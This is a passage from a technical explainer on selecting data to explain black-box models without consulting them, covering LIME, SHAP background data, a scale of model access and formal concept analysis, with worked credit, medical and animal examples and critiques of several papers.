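# Choosing data to explain a black-box model without consulting the model

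## What it means to choose data without consulting the model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable. Much of it deals with black-box models, whose outputs people can observe but whose internal workings are secret or too complex to read. Anyone who explains such a model has to choose some data to explain it with. They can consult the model when choosing, or they can use the dataset alone, looking at which records resemble each other, which are typical and which attributes tend to occur together.

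A lender might use a black-box model to decide credit applications. Each application is an instance (one record in a dataset) with attributes, also called features, such as age, income and debt-to-income ratio. An analyst trying to explain the model can send it any application, real or invented, and get back a decision, but she cannot see how the model reaches it. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) describes harder versions of her task, in which the analyst has only a fixed set of past decisions or does not know every attribute the model uses.

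Suppose the lender has 50,000 past applications on file. Nobody will read 50,000 explanations, so the analyst must choose which predictions to explain. If she wants to illustrate the model's behaviour with examples, she must choose those too, and ordinary borrowers will give a different impression from unusual ones. Many methods compare an applicant with other people, so she must also choose those people's records, which practitioners call background data. Finally, she must choose which group each summary covers, perhaps all applicants or perhaps the young and the old separately, since an average over everyone can hide opposite effects in the two groups.

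### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or population. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define both precisely for a loan model $f$. They look for a small set $K$ of attributes that largely settles the decision. For one applicant $x$, they measure the relevance of $K$ by

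$$\mathbb{P}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid z_K = x_K)}\,[f(z) = f(x)],$$

the probability that a random applicant $z$ who matches $x$ on the attributes in $K$ gets the same decision. In their example the model refuses an applicant who has little debt but whose income falls below its threshold. Income alone is a good local explanation here, because the model would probably refuse anyone else with that income, whatever their age.

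The global version averages this probability over applicants $x$ drawn from the population. Income alone may now score badly, because the decision can also depend on debt for better-paid applicants. Income and debt ratio together score better because they divide applicants into groups, such as those with high income and low debt, within which the model's decisions are consistent.

Many other global explanations are also averages of local ones. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) write this average as $G = \mathbb{E}_X[g(X)]$, where $g$ is the local explanation, and use "foreground data" to mean the subset of records being averaged. A different subset can give a different explanation of the same model.

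### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used local methods. It is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may still be simple close to one instance (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME therefore fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, only near that instance.

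The procedure first rewrites the instance $x$ as a string of ones, one for each component that a person could understand, such as a word in a document or an attribute of an applicant. It then makes thousands of altered copies by switching random components to zero. In a document, zero means deleting the word. In a table of applicants it means replacing the value with a random draw or a reference value, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants. LIME queries the black box on every copy, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear model $g$ to the answers:

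$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; in the usual linear version, it caps the number of non-zero weights in $g$ at a fixed value. Those non-zero weights are the explanation. For the refused applicant, the analyst might see a large negative weight on income and a small positive one on debt ratio.

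Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they already knew which words mattered, at most ten per review. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for small text models, but the result may not hold for a credit model with correlated attributes. Knab and colleagues list several known weaknesses: the altered copies may miss the part of the decision boundary that matters, a linear surrogate may fit badly even near the instance, and two runs on the same instance may give different explanations.

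### SHAP and its background data

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the attributes and the payoff is the model's output. Each attribute receives its average contribution over all the groups, or coalitions, of other attributes that it could join:

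$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

There are $d$ attributes, $S$ is a coalition, and $v(S)$ is the output the model gives when it knows only the attributes in $S$. Most models cannot run on half an application, however. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known values, then simplify the calculation by treating attributes as independent. In practice the software fills the absent attributes from background records $Z$ and averages the results:

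$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{[d]\setminus S})\bigr].$$

An invented example shows how much an explanation depends on $Z$. The model approves (output 1) anyone with an income of at least 30,000 and a debt ratio of at most 40%, and refuses (output 0) everyone else. The applicant earns 25,000 and has a debt ratio of 20%. One background consists of four past applicants, whose incomes and debt ratios are (50,000, 20%), (50,000, 60%), (20,000, 20%) and (60,000, 30%). The other contains only the two whom the model approved.

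| | All four applicants | Approved applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with income known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with debt ratio known | 0.75 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of income | −0.625 | −1 |
| SHAP value of debt ratio | +0.125 | 0 |

Both columns are correct. In each, the two SHAP values add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the background average. But low debt counts somewhat in the applicant's favor in the left-hand column and contributes nothing in the right-hand one, although the applicant and the model are the same. This is because the left-hand column compares the applicant with past applicants in general, and the right-hand one with successful applicants only.

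SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a set of cluster centres for larger ones. Many users draw a random sample instead. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whose application is refused. One run attributes the refusal mainly to credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run, with the same model and application, ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. On a larger credit dataset, with 100 randomly drawn background records, the top attribute differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for one neural network. Some of this variation may come from the random choice of coalitions, which the software did not hold fixed.

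*RelShap* (2026), which describes a method for relational data, treats the choice between the training set and the full dataset as almost immaterial when the two have similar distributions. It warns instead about skewed or manipulated backgrounds. This is compatible with Alice's case, because two large pools of similar people may well be interchangeable even though two samples of 100 from the same pool are not.

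### Model-agnostic is not model-independent

LIME and the general version of SHAP are model-agnostic, meaning they work for any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a position paper, argues for separating explanations from models in this way so that a lender, for example, can replace its model and keep its explanation method. But a model-agnostic method still consults the model, often thousands of times to explain a single prediction.

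Model-independent selection is a stricter idea that means choosing instances or groups from the dataset alone, without the model's outputs or internals. The analyst's selection is model-independent if she could have run her procedure before any model existed and it would still pick the same records if the lender replaced its neural network with a decision tree.

The test applies only to how the records are selected. The explanation step, which produces the account of the model, may or may not query the model. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter by Molnar, describes model-agnostic methods as a sequence: sample data, change it, get the model's predictions, and aggregate the results. An analyst can do the sampling without the model and still use it in the later steps. For example, she might cluster applicants by age and income, take one person from each cluster, and run LIME on those people.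 *Guided-LIME*, by Sangroya, Rastogi and colleagues, does something similar with rules extracted from the training data. In the strictest case, the explanation step doesn't query the model either, and the reader gets only examples or rules from the data.

### A scale for how much a selection uses

Selection methods differ in how much they need from the model, and it helps to place them on a scale of five steps.

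1. Inputs only. The analyst looks at the applicants' attributes and nothing else. Clustering belongs here, and so does the method of Baniecki and colleagues, who pick a small representative sample before they query anything.
2. Inputs and true labels. She also knows what really happened, for instance whether a borrower repaid, which a lender learns only for the loans it made. She could then choose typical repaid loans and typical defaults as prototypes, instances that each represent many others.
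3. The model's outputs. She picks or groups records by what the model predicted. *CFIRE* (2025), a method for turning local explanations into rules, starts by sorting instances by predicted class. The background of approved applicants in the table above also belongs at this step.
4. Explanations already computed from the model. SP-LIME, the selection procedure published alongside LIME, explains every candidate first and then picks a varied set. *ExplainReduce* (2025) likewise reduces a large collection of local surrogates to a few.
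5. The model's internals. She uses weights, gradients or activations. Methods that choose training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction, the kind that *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) evaluates, usually need this access.

Steps 1 and 2 are model-independent. A procedure with several stages takes the number of the highest step that its selection reaches. This number measures only access, not the quality of the selection. Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because an accurate model's predictions mostly match the true labels. The predictions and labels differ where the model makes mistakes, and those are often the cases that most need explaining.

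### Reasons for leaving the model out, and the main worry

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reaches its decisions, a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes from the researcher Camburu. An explanation can give a sound argument for the right answer and still be unfaithful if the model reached that answer another way.

In a loan example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. Nobody can observe a black box's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. These measures can disagree across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) develops a measure based on whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour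 on related inputs.

The most practical reason to ignore the model while choosing data, even when the aim is to explain it faithfully, is to save computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain each prediction of a large image network, so explaining 50,000 predictions would have taken almost a year. Explanations can still be slow on newer hardware. Hwang and colleagues report about 24 hours on one modern graphics processor for 9,000 credit applications, with 100 background records and 1,024 coalitions. A selection at step 4 requires explanations of all the candidates before most of them can be discarded. A selection at step 1 makes no queries and can also reduce the number needed later. Baniecki and colleagues often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third of the model evaluations.

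The same selection also works for more than one model. A lender that retrains its model every quarter can explain predictions for the same fifty applicants each time, so any change in the explanations comes from the new model or from randomness in the explainer.

When an analyst uses LIME's explanations to decide which LIME explanations to show, any error in LIME affects both what readers see about each case and which cases they see. If LIME wrongly ignores an attribute, the analyst has no reason to include the applicants for whom that attribute was decisive. Choosing cases from the data keeps LIME's errors from influencing which cases are shown, although the explanations can still be wrong.

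One serious worry about all this is that the structure of the data may not be the structure of the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they computed SHAP values by filling in absent attributes independently of the known ones, body mass index correctly got no credit, since the model didn't use it. It did get credit when they respected the correlations in the data, because it varies along with attributes that the model uses.

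They found that the difference matters to borrowers. Using a model of loan defaults, they let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten attributes to the average, in the order that each kind of explanation ranked them. The ranking that ignored correlations lowered the predicted risk far more. But in a genetics experiment, where they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, the ranking that respected correlations recovered more of the 40. Correlations in the data are therefore useful for learning about the world but can mislead us about a particular model.

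How much this matters depends on what the analyst does after selecting the data. If she presents patterns in the data as the explanation, they can be false of the model, as with body mass index. If she instead queries the model about each chosen applicant, every explanation may be faithful and the set can still mislead. Suppose the model treats self-employed applicants under 25 strangely, and only thirty of the 50,000 fit that description. A selection that favours typical borrowers will probably miss all thirty, and the analyst will have fifty accurate explanations with no sign of the problem.

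## Relations among attributes and the concept lattice

An analyst who wants to describe the lender's 50,000 applications without consulting the model can start by looking for attributes that occur together. Perhaps everyone in the file with a mortgage also has a current account, and nearly everyone under 25 has a short credit history. Formal concept analysis is a mathematical method that finds such relations in a table and uses them to sort the records into overlapping groups. Rudolf Wille's research group in Darmstadt began developing it around 1980, according to the short introduction *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (Vargas-García and Wachtel, 2024). Researchers have since tried to explain black-box models with it, hoping that people will find rules easier to read than numerical weights.

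### From a table to a lattice

The method starts from a formal context $(G, M, I)$. Here $G$ is a set of objects (the instances), $M$ is a set of attributes, and $I$ is the relation that records which object has which attribute. Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Explainable AI using Formal Concept Lattice*, use seven animals and nine attributes:

| | Breathes in water | Can fly | Has beak | Has hands | Has skeleton | Has wings | Lives in water | Is viviparous | Produces light |
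|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | | × | | | × | × | | × | |
| Eagle | | × | × | | × | × | | | |
| Monkey | | | | × | × | | | × | |
| Parrot fish | × | | × | | × | | × | | |
| Penguin | | | × | | × | × | × | | |
| Shark | × | | | | × | | × | | |
| Lantern fish | × | | | | × | | × | | × |

("Viviparous" means bearing live young.) Two derivation operators lead from animals to attributes and back. For a set of animals $A$, the set $A'$ contains every attribute they all share. For a set of attributes $B$, the set $B'$ contains every animal that has them all:

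$$A' = \{m \in M : g\,I\,m \text{ for all } g \in A\}, \qquad B' = \{g \in G : g\,I\,m \text{ for all } m \in B\}.$$

The shark and the lantern fish share three attributes: they breathe in water, have a skeleton and live in water. The parrot fish is the only other animal with all three. The three fish together still share exactly those attributes, so applying the operators again changes nothing.

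A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. The set of animals $A$ is its extent and the set of attributes $B$ is its intent. Nothing can be added to either set, because no other animal has all three attributes and no other attribute belongs to all three fish.

Concepts have an order. One lies below another, as a more specific concept, if its extent is contained in the other's:

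$$(A_1, B_1) \le (A_2, B_2) \iff A_1 \subseteq A_2 \iff B_2 \subseteq B_1.$$

Four animals in the table live in water, and the only other attribute they all have is a skeleton. These four animals and two attributes form a concept, which lies above the fish concept because it also includes the penguin and omits breathing in water. The concept lattice is the set of all concepts, ordered in this way. The lattice for this table has 16 concepts, from a top concept with all seven animals, whose only shared attribute is a skeleton, to a bottom concept with no animals.

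In *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, Kwuida and Ignatov (2021) point out that a concept lattice, unlike most clustering, lets an object belong to several groups at once and gives the attributes that each group's members share. For example, a penguin is grouped with an eagle because both have a beak and wings, and with a fish because both live in water.

### Implications and association rules

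An implication $B \Rightarrow D$ holds if every object with all the attributes in $B$ also has all those in $D$, or in symbols $B' \subseteq D'$. Its support is the number of objects that have all the attributes in both $B$ and $D$.

Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah treat every value of an attribute as something an animal can have, so "cannot fly" counts just as "can fly" does. To find what living in water implies, take the four animals that live in water and compare their rows. They agree that they cannot fly, have no hands, have a skeleton and are not viviparous. They disagree about breathing in water, beaks, wings and light. The rule is therefore

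$$\text{lives in water} \Rightarrow \text{cannot fly, no hands, has skeleton, not viviparous},$$

with a support of 4. It is an exact truth about the table and false of the world, because whales live in water and bear live young. Adding one whale to the data would remove the last part of the rule.

Many implications follow from others, so a list can leave them out. *Meta-Modelling in Formal Concept Analysis* (2024) gives the standard way to choose a list that is complete (every valid implication follows from it) and non-redundant (no entry follows from the rest). The list has one rule, $P \Rightarrow P''$, for each pseudo-intent $P$. A pseudo-intent is a set of attributes $P$ that is not an intent ($P \ne P''$) and that contains $Q''$ for every smaller pseudo-intent $Q$ inside it. For the animals, with only the crosses counted, one entry is that every animal has a skeleton. Another is that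 animals that have a skeleton and breathe in water also live in water. The rule that animals that breathe in water have skeletons needs no entry, because it follows from the first entry.

In a large file, a single mistyped record can destroy an implication that the other 49,999 support. An association rule tolerates exceptions and reports how many there are:

$$\text{support} = |(B \cup D)'|, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{|(B \cup D)'|}{|B'|}.$$

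"Lives in water, therefore breathes in water" has a support of 3 and a confidence of 3/4, since the penguin is an exception. An implication is an association rule with a confidence of 1. Some authors divide the support by the total number of objects, which would make it 3/7 here.

So far the analyst has used only the inputs, which is step 1 on the scale. If she adds a column for whether each borrower repaid, she moves to step 2. She can also use implications to pick the instances that LIME explains, or use frequent combinations of attributes as subgroups. Later sections cover both uses.

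### The number of concepts and the choice of cut-offs

A context can have as many as $2^{\min(|G|,|M|)}$ concepts (Schmitt, 2026, *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*). The maximum is $2^7 = 128$ for the animals, just over a million for a loan file with 20 yes-or-no attributes, and over a billion for one with 30.

Real tables usually have far fewer concepts than the maximum, because most combinations never occur. In *Automatic Textual Explanations of Concept Lattices*, Hirth, Horn and colleagues (2023) analysed a table of 56 meals and 37 spices and found 531 concepts, where the maximum was about 137 billion. But 531 is still a lot to read, and they observe that even trained users cannot cope with large lattices. They therefore cover the diagram with about 100 standard patterns and describe each one with a ready-made text, which is still a long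 explanation for a table of 56 rows.

Most other remedies compute only part of the lattice. Schmitt keeps only the concepts that a single object or attribute generates, so there are at most $|G| + |M|$. In *CNC-TP*, Souissi, Boissier and Meddouri (2026) present a classifier that uses a partial lattice of the concepts they judge most relevant.

Data miners more often keep the frequent concepts. They call an intent a closed itemset, meaning a combination of attributes to which nothing can be added without losing some of the records that have it. An algorithm can list the closed frequent itemsets one at a time, with a guaranteed limit on the time between them. They carry the same information as the full list of frequent combinations and can be exponentially fewer, which is why *CFIRE* uses them to combine local explanations. *CFIRE* does this at step 4, but the mathematics would be the same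 on raw data.

A frequency threshold excludes small groups from the lattice. If the lender keeps only combinations that at least 1% of applicants share, a group needs 500 members to be included. The threshold therefore removes the group of thirty self-employed applicants under 25, whom the model treats strangely, before anyone has queried the model about them.

The other difficulty is that incomes and ages are numbers, and a context records only whether an object has an attribute. The analyst must divide each range of values into categories and make each category an attribute. In an example from Kwuida and Ignatov, gender, age, education and salary become 11 yes-or-no attributes, such as "young" and "high salary".

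Which rules hold can depend on the income cut-offs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000. If the analyst's bands break at 30,000, the rule "low income, therefore refused" holds without exception when she adds the model's decisions to the table. If they break at 25,000 and 40,000, the middle band contains people on both sides of the threshold, so no rule based on income alone holds for it. An analyst who chooses the bands without consulting the model cannot know where the threshold is. Narrower bands bring her closer to it, but they add attributes and so increase the number of possible concepts.

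### One lattice for each class

There are two main ways to get an explanation from a concept lattice, and they use the model at different stages. In the first, the analyst builds the lattice as a classifier from true labels, then compares it with the model.

Kwuida and Ignatov illustrate such a classifier with eight past credit applicants, four with positive outcomes and four with negative ones. They build the concepts of each class separately. A hypothesis for a class is an intent from that class that no applicant in the other class has in full. "High salary" is a hypothesis for the positive class, and "secondary education" and "man with a low salary" are hypotheses for the negative class.

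They then classify four new applicants. One has a high salary and matches only a positive hypothesis. Another, a man with secondary education and a low salary, matches two negative ones. A third matches nothing, so the classifier leaves her undetermined. The last, an older man with secondary education and a high salary, matches hypotheses from both classes, so the method treats his case as contradictory. They regard the option of not answering as valuable in medicine and finance, where a wrong decision has serious consequences.

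In *Using Formal Concept Analysis to Explain Black Box Deep Learning Classification Models*, Sangroya, Anantaram and colleagues (2019) use a classifier of this type to explain a neural network that predicts diabetes. They trained the network on 540 patient records and tested it on 150. They built one lattice from the training records of patients with diabetes and another from those of patients without it. The classifier assigns a new patient to the class whose lattice matches the patient's attributes.

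The cut-offs come from an ontology, a formal dictionary of medical terms and the relations between them. It defines a diastolic blood pressure below 70 as low and above 100 as high, and a body mass index below 23 as normal. One example patient, Aarav, has a body mass index of 23.2, so in the lattice he shares no body-mass attribute with a patient at 22.9.

| | Neural network | Lattice classifier |
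|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| Precision | 77% | 72% |
| Recall | 63% | 90% |

Recall is the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The lattice was slightly more accurate overall, and Sangroya and colleagues suggest that the network might do better with more data.

For each test patient, the explanation procedure queries the network once, on the original record, and counts an output above 0.5 as a positive. It also classifies that record with the lattices. It then changes one attribute at a time, sends each altered record to the lattice classifier but not to the network, and notes whether the answer changes.

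The sensitivities therefore describe the lattice. Sangroya and colleagues report that blood pressure mattered most for a prediction of diabetes, at 16.4%, and age least, at 5.4%. For a prediction of no diabetes, body mass index mattered most, at 45.3%. These figures may also describe the network, but only if it responds to altered records as the lattice does, which the experiment does not test. Plasma glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, ranked third for the prediction of diabetes and seventh of eight for the prediction of no diabetes. The network might rely on glucose far more heavily than these rankings suggest, and the procedure could not detect it.

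The paper does not report how often the two classifiers agree, even on unaltered records. Their scores allow a rough estimate, if precision and recall refer to the same class for both. For each test patient who is actually positive, the network gives about 0.63/0.77 = 0.82 positive answers and the lattice about 0.90/0.72 = 1.25. The accuracies imply that 80 to 90 of the 150 patients are actually positive. The lattice therefore gives at least about 35 more positive answers than the network, and the two must disagree on at least that many patients, nearly a quarter of the test set.

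Another problem with the pseudocode is that it credits an attribute to a class even when the attribute has no effect. When the two classifiers agree about a patient, it credits an attribute to class 0 if changing it alters the lattice's output, and to class 1 if it doesn't.

The printed rules are also hard to accept as exact implications. One premise appears twice, with supports of 41 and 178. If the rules were exact, the groups they cover could not overlap, so their supports could not total more than the 540 training records. They total 639 even using only the smaller of those two figures. The rules may be association rules with exceptions that the paper does not report.

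This selection is at step 2 because the lattices come from inputs and true labels. This does no harm by itself. An analyst could keep the lattices and also send the altered records to the network to learn which attributes it responds to. Trying one change per attribute, with eight attributes and 150 patients, would take about 1,200 queries, fewer than LIME often needs for a single prediction.

### Attaching the model's answers to the lattice

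Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah take the other route and put the model's own outputs into the lattice. Their method has five steps:

1. Build a lattice from the dataset and extract its implications with their supports, leaving out redundant ones.
2. Generate synthetic records. The user sets a cutoff, and the program produces every combination of attribute values that obeys all the implications with at least that much support.
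3. Build a second lattice from the synthetic records.
4. Query the model on each synthetic record and pass the answer up to every concept that contains the record, so that each concept collects a set of predicted classes.
5. To explain one instance, go through the concepts that fit it, starting with those that need the fewest attributes, and report the classes that each one rules out.

The cutoff has a large effect on the second step. For the seven animals, the number of synthetic records grows as follows:

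| Cutoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | 7 | 7 | 8 | 42 | 192 | 256 |

At a cutoff of 1, every implication applies, and only the original animals obey them all. At a cutoff of 6, the only implication left is that every animal has a skeleton. The other eight attributes vary freely, which gives $2^8 = 256$ combinations, including animals that breathe in water without living in it. A low cutoff keeps the records realistic, while a high one separates attributes that always occur together in the data but means querying the model on animals that cannot exist. SHAP users face the same choice when they decide whether to fill in absent attributes independently of the known ones.

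After the fourth step, a concept with a single predicted class gives a positive rule, such as "breathes in water, therefore fish". A class missing from a concept gives a negative rule, such as "no beak, therefore not a bird". These rules form the global explanation.

The local explanation of the eagle first rules out "mammal", because the eagle is not viviparous, and "fish", because it does not breathe in water, which leaves only "bird". Having wings supports that answer with a confidence of 2/3, because the bat also has wings. Having a beak and not breathing in water together support it with a confidence of 1. The method also looks for close neighbours in the lattice with a different prediction, and finds that removing the beak and making the eagle viviparous would change the prediction to "mammal".

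The first three steps don't involve the model, so the choice of records to query is at step 1 on the scale. The choice of concepts to report as rules depends on predicted classes and is at step 3. The important difference from the diabetes study is that every rule here summarises the model's actual predictions.

### Explaining by legs when the model ignores legs

Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah tested the method on the Zoo dataset, a public table of animals with 16 attributes and seven classes. The model was a decision tree with 90.9% accuracy. A decision tree's rules are readable, so the researchers could compare the explanations with what the model does. They set the cutoff to 1, which left the synthetic data the same as the original.

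The tree asks first about milk, then about feathers, fins and a backbone. For animals with a backbone it goes on to ask whether they are aquatic, and for the rest whether they are predators. Some of the lattice's rules match it directly: animals that give milk are mammals, and animals with feathers are birds. But the lattice also produced this one:

$$\text{two legs} \Rightarrow \text{bird or mammal}.$$

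The tree never uses the number of legs. Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah explain that every two-legged animal in the dataset gives milk or has feathers, and that the tree uses those attributes. They conclude that the lattice's rules can be verified and are exact.

For any two-legged animal in the table, the rule correctly predicts that the tree's output will be "bird" or "mammal". This doesn't show that the tree responds to legs, and changing the number of legs in any record leaves its prediction unchanged. The rule can also fail outside the table. For example, the tree would classify a record with two legs and fins but no milk or feathers as "fish". The dataset contains no such animal, and the cutoff of 1 kept such records out of the synthetic data.

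Other explanations in the test have the same weakness. For one reptile, the combination "not aquatic, toothed, no legs" leads to the right class with full confidence, but the tree's path to that prediction uses only the first of these three attributes.

A rule like this could mislead a borrower. Suppose the lender's model looks only at income, and every past applicant with four credit cards happened to have a low income. The lattice would then contain the rule "four credit cards, therefore refused". An auditor could rely on this rule to describe how the model treated past applicants, but an applicant who cancels a card in the hope of approval would be refused again. The same kind of correlation explains why body mass index was wrongly credited in the mortality study by Chen and colleagues.

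The method can address this by raising the cutoff. If the synthetic animals included two-legged ones with fins and neither milk nor feathers, the tree would classify some of them as fish and the rule would disappear. But if no implications restrict the combinations, the Zoo attributes allow $2^{15} \times 6 = 196{,}608$ records (the number of legs takes six values and the rest are yes-or-no). The program would have to query the model on all of them and then build a lattice from the answers. Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah leave larger datasets to future work. Their sanity tests of the method are discussed later, with the other tests of faithfulness.

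### Models that assign several labels

Some models give an instance more than one label, such as both Python and MySQL for a question on a programming site. *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis* (Radja, Djouadi and Tabia, 2025) extends the lattice approach to such models.

To explain one prediction, the method uses only the inputs to find the instance's 10 to 100 nearest neighbours in the dataset, then gets the model's label for each. It pairs every label with every attribute. For example, a question has the pair (MySQL, "database") if it contains the word "database" and the model labels it MySQL. This pairing turns a three-way relation among instances, attributes and labels into an ordinary context, which the method uses to compute the concepts. When two concepts have the same labels, the method aims to drop the one that covers fewer instances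 and needs more attributes.

From the concepts that remain they derive decisive attribute sets. They define a decisive attribute set as the smallest set of attributes that makes the model predict a label whatever the values of the other attributes. This is a strong claim, and their own worked example contradicts it. It has six instances, three attributes and three labels:

| Instance | Attributes present | Labels predicted |
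|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $a_1, a_2$ | $c_1, c_3$ |
| $x_2$ | $a_1$ | $c_1$ |
| $x_3$ | $a_1, a_3$ | $c_1$ |
| $x_4$ | $a_3$ | $c_2$ |
| $x_5$ | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | $c_1, c_3$ |
| $x_6$ | $a_1, a_2$ | $c_1, c_3$ |

The method finds that $a_3$ alone is decisive for $c_2$, but $x_3$ and $x_5$ also have $a_3$, and the model does not give them $c_2$. As an association rule, "$a_3$, therefore $c_2$" has a confidence of only 1/3. The method misses this because it pairs attributes with labels. An instance that has the attribute but not the label lacks the pair, as does an instance that has neither, so counterexamples cannot be identified from the context.

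A similar objection applies to their importance score, which is the share of a label's instances covered by concepts containing the attribute. In their medical example, loose cough scores 1.0 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and wheezing scores 0.5. But a symptom that every patient had would score 1.0 for every disease, even though it could not help tell one disease from another.

Their most detailed case study uses a deliberately small dataset of about 500 Stack Overflow questions, with 100 words as attributes and five labels. For one question and its 50 nearest neighbours, a classifier based on random forests labelled 36 of the neighbours MySQL, and the method produced 17 decisive sets for that label. The most common was the word "sqlalchemy" (a database toolkit for Python), which accounted for nine neighbours. The sets also included "database" and "mysql", which is reassuring.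 But "login", "change" and the pair "position" and "can" each accounted for only one neighbour, and each looks like a coincidence.

Radja and colleagues attach a coverage figure to each rule. For "sqlalchemy" it is 0.18, or nine out of 50. This figure is support, not confidence, so it does not show how many neighbours contained the word but did not get the label.

The explanations also grow quickly with the number of neighbours, to sizes few people would call compact. Over ten test questions, the average number of decisive sets for MySQL rose from about 1 with ten neighbours to about 43 with 100. On a dataset of Yelp restaurant reviews with 671 attributes, the same classifier needed an average of 76 decisive sets for the label "food is good" with 100 neighbours.

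Run times were under a quarter of a second on Stack Overflow. On aviation safety reports with 500 attributes and 22 labels, the run time for one of the three classifiers rose from 22 seconds with 20 neighbours to 1,200 seconds with 100. The method saves queries because it needs the model's predictions only for the neighbours. Radja and colleagues also claim high local fidelity, but in their experiments they counted and timed the explanations without measuring how well the explanations matched the model.

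### Comparing the model's rules with the data's

A rule can hold in the data, in the model's behaviour, or in both, and the methods above tend to merge the two. López Rodríguez, de las Peñas Cabrera and Hernández Solano (2025), in *Logical validation of neural networks*, propose to measure the difference. Their procedure makes small changes to an instance, as LIME does, and records the network's answers in a local context. It then computes a complete, non-redundant list of implications from that context and checks each one against the original training data. The score is the share that also hold there:

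$$\text{LLC}(g) = \frac{|\{\varphi \in \Sigma_g : \varphi \text{ holds in the training data}\}|}{|\Sigma_g|},$$

where $\Sigma_g$ is the list of local implications around the instance $g$. If eight out of ten hold, the score is 0.8.

So far this is a research plan without results. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because the network may have learned something false, or the altered copies may be so unlike any real record that rules about them need not hold in the data. López Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest training networks to raise the score. That would make a network match its training data more closely, including any accidents in the data, such as the missing whale in the animal table.

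Other work from 2026 applies lattices to the network's internals, at step 5 on the scale. Schmitt translates small networks into logic. Each network must have a single layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. Its inputs are products, one for each combination of present and absent attributes, so ten attributes need 1,024 inputs.

Such a network is linear for any fixed pattern of active units, with one weight per input. Schmitt rounds these weights to a few binary digits and arranges the digits in a three-way table of patterns, inputs and digit positions. He then converts the table's concepts, which are its largest solid blocks of ones, into logic trees. He reports that the trees preserve the network's ability to classify. Because the rules come from the weights, they cannot include an attribute merely because it accompanies an important one, as happened with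 legs in the Zoo test. However, the method needs full access to the network and works only for a handful of attributes.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines concepts that pair groups of neurons with ideas that people recognise. With $d$ neurons there are at most $2^d$ such concepts, so the earlier problem of size is worse here.

Lattices can also guide a model's training. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) build a lattice from image classes and their attributes and use it to train a network in stages. Early layers learn general attributes, such as whiskers and fur, that narrow an image down to cat, dog, lion or tiger. A later layer can learn "domesticated", which leaves cat and dog. To match layers to lattice levels, they cluster the images by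 each layer's internal representation and count the classes in a typical cluster. Layers whose clusters still mix many classes learn the lattice's general levels.

They report that the network's internal representations are more interpretable, and that people can correct its attributes at several levels, which affects its predictions more. A lender willing to replace its model could try something similar, but that would not help the analyst who has to explain the model already in use.

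## Choosing which predictions to explain

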